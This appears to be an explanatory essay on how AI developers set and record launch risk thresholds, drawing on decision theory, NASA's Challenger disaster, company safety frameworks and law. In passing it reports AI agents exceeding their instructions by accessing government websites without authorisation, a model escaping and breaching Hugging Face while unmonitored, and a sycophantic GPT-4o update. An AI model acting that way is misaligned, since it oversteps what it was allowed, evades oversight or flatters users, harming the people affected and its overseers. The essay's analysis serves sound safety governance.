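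A wrong launch may also have looked unusually damaging in late September. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation. Another agent acting without authorisation that week could have harmed the company more than the same failure in a quiet month.

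The cancellation still hurt OpenAI. It came a day before the company's developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Holding a launch is better evidence of caution when it hurts the company than when nobody was waiting for the product. The decision is therefore informative about OpenAI's direction. Jackson gives the company credit for it but argues that a private company shouldn't be making such decisions.

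OpenAI's decisions on the three models don't reveal its threshold, however. It hasn't published its probability that any of them was seriously flawed, or an estimate of how bad a wrong launch or a wrong hold would be. The rates in its system cards measure particular kinds of behaviour in particular tests, and converting them into the probability of a serious flaw requires further assumptions. If the stakes were equal and OpenAI used a single threshold, one can infer that it judged GPT-6.1 Astra more likely to be seriously flawed than either of the models it released. Even knowing OpenAI's probabilities would only narrow the threshold to a range. If it had put them at no more than 3% for the released models and 9% for the cancelled one, its threshold could lie anywhere between 3% and 9%, which would mean it considered a wrong launch somewhere from 10 to 32 times as bad as a wrong hold.

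## Setting the rule for the next launch

If the invented company can only launch fully or hold, it has two candidate thresholds for the chance of a serious flaw. Its payoff table gives 9.1%, and its seven earlier decisions give about 6.5%. An agent with a 5% chance passes under either, but one with an 8% chance passes only under the 9.1% threshold. The company should write its rule before it has an agent that falls between the two, because people with a finished product tend to favour whichever threshold lets it through.

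### Whether past decisions should set the bar

One argument for following the revealed threshold is consistency. The company held an agent at 6% and launched another at 7% with the same stakes, and no threshold can justify both decisions. Research on expert judgement suggests that consistency is valuable in itself. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses from a personality test. For most of them, the formula was right more often than the clinician, because it applied the clinician's reasoning without the day-to-day noise. The analogy is limited because Goldberg could check the diagnoses against the patients' actual conditions, whereas a company that consistently applies too high a threshold will keep taking too much risk.

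Past decisions can also put a number on a vague principle. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but two executives could agree on those words with quite different probabilities in mind. In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

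The first argument against basing the rule on a company's past launches is that a good record can come from luck. A company that launched four agents, each with a 15% chance of a serious flaw, would have a 52% chance of seeing no serious flaws. Its record would then look as good as a careful company's, and a rule based on that record would lead it to take the same risk again.

A run of good luck can also change what people consider acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back safely with more damage, they took this as evidence that the joint could tolerate it.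 Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA challenged it. The launch went ahead, and the seven people on board died.

Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which had allowed them to accept each new anomaly, so telling staff to obey the rules would not have prevented the disaster. The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one were also much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because by the 3/n limit they could not rule out a failure rate of about 12% per flight.

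Suppose the invented company starts with a threshold of 6.5% and raises it by a tenth after each launch that goes well. If every launch goes well, the threshold will pass the table's 9.1% by the fifth launch and reach 13.9% after the eighth. Even if each agent's risk of a serious flaw is right at the threshold, there is a 46% chance that none of the eight will have one, leaving the company with no warning that its threshold is too high. One good launch justifies a far smaller change. If the company thinks its 6.5% risk estimate is equally likely to be accurate or half the true figure, one agent without a serious flaw should lower its average estimate only from 9.75% to about 9.63%.

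The remaining objection is that a launch record shows what risks executives were willing to accept, partly on behalf of people who never consented. If the company itself would receive $15 million of the $20 million gain and bear $40 million of the $200 million loss, its self-interested threshold would be a 27% chance of loss. A long, consistent record of launches at a 20% chance would then show only that other people bore most of the risk.

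These objections are much stronger when the revealed threshold is higher than the stated one. A higher threshold may come from risky launches that went well by luck, but a lower one may reflect a cost that the payoff table omits. In the invented company's case, holding an agent at 8% would lose $2.4 million if the table's cost ratio of 10 is right, while launching it would lose $4.6 million if the revealed ratio of 14.4 is right. Unless the company is fairly confident in its table, it should use the lower threshold until it knows why the two differ. A staged launch, if possible, would be better than either holding or launching fully, and worth about $6 million at the table's payoffs.

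### When stated and revealed tolerance differ

The company can close the gap by changing its practice, changing its statement or correcting its risk estimates. It should check the estimates first, because a revealed threshold calculated from the wrong probabilities isn't a tolerance anybody chose. If the true probabilities were double the estimates, the company's revealed threshold would be 13% rather than 6.5%. A company that seemed more cautious than its statement would actually have been less cautious, and changing its practice or statement based on the original estimates would have widened the gap.

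OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved this kind of mistake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If so, OpenAI had not knowingly accepted the risk of an unmonitored break-in, and it needed better estimates of what its models could do as well as the stricter monitoring it then introduced.

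If the estimates hold up, the company should show its executives the gap between the stated tolerance and their past decisions, and ask whether they still endorse that tolerance. If they do, they should change how they make launch decisions. If they find that the past decisions reflect a real harm, such as the loss of customers' trust, they should add it to the payoff table and revise the stated tolerance.

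The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The third version, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, replaced this with two lists. One covers what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other gives more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If a careful developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

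GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave the change qualified support. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Both points seem right, and the second applies within a single company too. Rewriting a statement is usually the easiest of the three repairs, and a company that does it whenever the statement becomes inconvenient has no standard. It helps to ask whether the company would have made the same change with no product waiting. In Anthropic's favour, it says in the policy that the situation described there had not yet arisen, so it was not excusing a particular launch. But nobody will now find out whether Anthropic would have kept its old commitment under pressure.

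Nine months later Anthropic went further than its statement required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. The same is true of p, which a hold can lower if the company uses the time to repair the agent, but not if everyone simply waits.

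### Turning a tolerance into a written rule

Governments have pressed developers to set their limits in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers specify risk thresholds beforehand and be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards aren't in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

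A risk threshold, such as the invented company's 9.1%, limits the probability of harm, its size or both. A capability threshold specifies something the model can do. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to such automation.

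Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test whether a model has reached one. But a capability threshold doesn't account for who will have access to the model or how well the safeguards work, and Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They also warn that estimates of rare catastrophes often give a very broad range instead of a clear line. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

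The invented company can do something similar with its tests. To launch fully instead of in stages, it needs p to be below 6.1%. If 20% of its agents are flawed before testing and sound agents always pass, a clean run brings p below 6.1% only if the test passes no more than 26% of flawed agents. The company can check that figure much more easily than it can check p, by planting known flaws in copies of the agent and counting how many the test catches.

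A threshold alone gives a team no reason to reduce the risk further once the agent has passed. British safety law deals with this by requiring employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that they must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, combines this duty with limits, suggesting that an industrial risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is generally intolerable for members of the public and that a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The duty to keep reducing the risk matters most between these two limits.

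Suppose that $4 million of repairs would lower the invented agent's p from 5% to 4%, reducing the expected loss by $2 million. The agent already passes, and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the repairs. But if the company counts a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, it has to make them, because they cost only twice the benefit. The weakness of this rule is that the developer usually estimates the cost, and a team in a hurry can conclude that almost anything is impracticable.

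### Testing the central estimate or the upper limit

A rule also has to specify which estimate to compare with the threshold. The company's central estimate of 5% is below the 9.1% threshold, but its upper limit of 15% is above it, so the company would launch under a rule that uses the central estimate and hold under one that uses the upper limit.

Raman and colleagues recommend designing thresholds with adequate safety margins and erring on the side of safety when data are limited, which favours testing the upper limit against the threshold. But the company's upper limit is three times its central estimate. If that ratio is typical, requiring the upper limit to be below 9.1% means requiring the central estimate to be below about 3%. The company would then be acting as if a wrong launch were 32 times as bad as a wrong hold, although it stated that it was ten times as bad.

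A company that chooses by expected value should therefore test the central estimate, after correcting any known bias. If its earlier estimates were too low by a factor of 1.5 on average, it should use 7.5% instead of 5%. Testing the upper limit suits a company that distrusts its estimates even after this correction, or one whose mistakes would harm people who never agreed to the risk. If staging is possible, such a company may still be able to launch in stages when the upper limit is too high for a full launch. At 15%, the agent fails the 6.1% test for a full launch but easily passes the 34.8% test for a staged one.

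Under the upper-limit version, a team can qualify for a full launch by gathering evidence. The top of the company's range is based on a flaw that shows up in 1 task in 840. If the agent passed about 770 independent tests instead of 300, the upper limit would fall to 9.1%, and passing about 1,130 would lower it to 6.1%. But a team can also narrow the range by claiming more precision than it has, so somebody outside the team should approve the method for calculating it.

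Companies should avoid adding safety margins in several places at once. If one analyst doubles p and another doubles the loss, the effective threshold for the original estimate falls from 9.1% to 2.4%, although each adjustment looks modest. The company should keep its best estimates in the payoff table and put the whole margin in the launch rule, where people can see it.

An apparent safety margin can also be false. On an earlier shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal by one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials said there was a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion meant something was wrong. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it designed a system to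 take no unauthorised actions, saw it take a few minor ones, and treated the gap between those and a major one as a safety margin.

### How three developers decide

The three leading American developers all tie their launch decisions to dangerous capabilities, but they differ in how they treat rivals and internal dissent. The table describes version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

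| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a hold | A High or Critical capability without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | No unconditional trigger in the industry-wide recommendations; the company judges whether benefits justify risks | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 version | A corporate governance body |
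| If a rival goes first | OpenAI may relax its safeguards on three conditions | Some commitments apply only if rivals make them too | Adoption may depend on what others do, under the February 2025 version |

In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. OpenAI's policy is unusually explicit about this. The Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it, and leadership also appoints its members for one-year terms. The group can still have influence if ignoring it would be embarrassing. OpenAI says it will document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations, with some limits. Anthropic has given more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to be independent of the company's financial interests. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able to request outside reviews of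 the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers since April 2026. This is a useful check on the evidence, but it doesn't let the trust veto a launch.

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition prevents a full race to the bottom, but it allows OpenAI's safeguards to fall to just above those of the least careful competitor.

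A rival's release is often a weaker reason to relax a rule than it seems. Suppose a rival releases an agent similar to the invented company's. Customers now lose less by waiting, so the gain from launching a sound agent falls from 20 to 12. If the danger is an accident caused by a flaw in the company's own agent, the loss is still 200 and the threshold falls from 9.1% to 5.7%, so the company should be stricter. If the danger is misuse, and criminals could do half the damage with the rival's product anyway, the loss falls to 100 and the threshold rises, but only to 10.7%.

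Astra exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes only the High standard in detail, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. In August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. Its training pause and tighter controls may have been good decisions, but OpenAI was still working out what the Critical standard required.

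### What the law requires

European and American law mostly regulate how a developer decides and let it choose the level of risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk and explain how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible errors and for how accurate similar assessments have been, which will be hard to set for a developer that has never scored its forecasts.

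In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies these requirements by recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. It considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. As an example of a safety margin, it cites its practice of treating a model as past a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it, but it doesn't give the margin as a number.

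California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also follow the framework, review it every year and publicly justify material changes within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the money at stake in a major launch. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

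California law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so the risk tolerance stated in that framework has some legal force. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to keep the statement vague, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A regulator could counter this by requiring a number, or at least an example of a result that would have stopped the launch.

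Law and company policy can also cover different harms. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the legal requirements, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would count only under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

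### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has published a fuller account of how to approve a release than most AI developers have. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues, describes how to assess the risk that would remain if a new version of the driving software went into service. It sets separate criteria for areas such as predicted collisions, collision avoidance, cybersecurity, traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that get stuck and block traffic. It also covers monitoring on the road after release and how approval decisions are governed.

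Separate criteria for minor and severe failures matter because a combined figure can hide an increase in the severe ones. Suppose a new version reduces minor crashes from 100 to 60 over the same distance but raises severe ones from 1 to 3. The total falls from 101 to 63, so a company that considered only the total would approve the release. A company launching an AI agent could similarly set one limit for minor errors and another for deleted records.

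The procedure also applies to every software release after the first launch. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update to a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. An organisation that fully reviews only new models will miss such cases.

AI developers can't copy all of Waymo's approach. Waymo can judge acceptable risk by comparing its cars with human drivers on the same roads. An agent that manages a company's accounts has no such benchmark, although its developer could measure how often human bookkeepers make serious mistakes. Detailed criteria also don't guarantee good results. A criterion on traffic rules can only catch problems in situations that somebody thought to test, and the school bus incidents in Austin continued for months after the paper appeared.

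### A record of the decision

The invented company can apply its rule by keeping a short record for each launch, and the table shows what it might write. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a more ambitious requirement for training, that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI regards that as an aspiration for now.

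| Entry | When to write it | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Before the final tests | Launch fully if the upper limit for p is below 6.1%, stage if it is below 34.8%, otherwise hold |
| Test plan | Before the final tests | 300 independent tasks, one attempt |
| Estimate | Before the launch meeting | p is 5%, with a range of 2% to 15%; each expert's own figures attached |
| Decision | At the meeting | Staged launch |
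| Grounds for reopening it | At the meeting | A confirmed deletion of records, or new tools for the agent |
| Exceptions | At the meeting | None |
| Forecasts to score | At the meeting | 20 to 60 confirmed complaints in the first month (80% range) |
| Review | At the meeting | After three months, then yearly |

Once a company has announced a launch date, it will be tempted to change its launch threshold instead of the date. It can guard against this by giving a dated copy of the threshold to someone outside the launch team, such as a board member, and applying any change only to later systems. Disclosing changes also helps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons in its contents, so readers at least know which ones changed.

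The test plan has to require the company to record every attempt, because a team under pressure can retest until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a flawed agent has a 20% chance of passing. If the team makes small changes that don't remove the flaw and runs a fresh set of tests each time, the agent has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A report that mentions only the passing run would be accurate, but it would mislead readers by leaving out the earlier failures.

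Experts estimating the risk of a launch should submit their figures before they learn what the executives hope to hear, and their pay shouldn't depend on the launch. Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If a company records only an agreed figure, nobody can later see a disagreement like this.

A company will sometimes have good reason to depart from its rule, for example to get a security fix to customers during an attack. The record should name the person who approved the exception, the reason, and the date it expires. Exceptions become dangerous when each one is used to justify the next, as happened at NASA. An auditor can check whether the exceptions all favor launching. If a company has made ten exceptions and all ten allowed a launch, it is accepting more risk than its written rule allows.

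Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower average is better. But serious flaws are too rare for the score to be a good test of a company's estimates of p. If 1 of 20 launched agents turns out to be seriously flawed, a company that always estimated 5% averages 0.0475, and one that always estimated 2% averages 0.0484. The difference is negligible, although the second company underestimated its risk by more than half.

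The company learns much faster by scoring forecasts of common events, such as complaints or false alarms. If only 9 of its first 20 ranges contain the true value when 80% should, its forecasters are almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated team would do that badly less than one time in a thousand. The forecasts have to be numerical. The main claims in Anthropic's August report use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which a reader can't score without knowing what probabilities they stand for.

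The main effect of commercial pressure on scoring is that it doesn't get done, because the people who could do it are busy with the next launch. Even when it is done, the score will be too favourable if the company misses failures. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only a week after it happened, according to Fortune, so a review during that week would not have counted it.

At each review, someone should plot the estimated p of every launch against the date, because a slow rise is easy to miss when looking at one launch at a time. The reviewers should be independent of the executives whose decisions they are judging. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it began letting outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out arrangements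 for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may still soften a criticism, so the company should agree in advance to publish the findings, including unwelcome ones.
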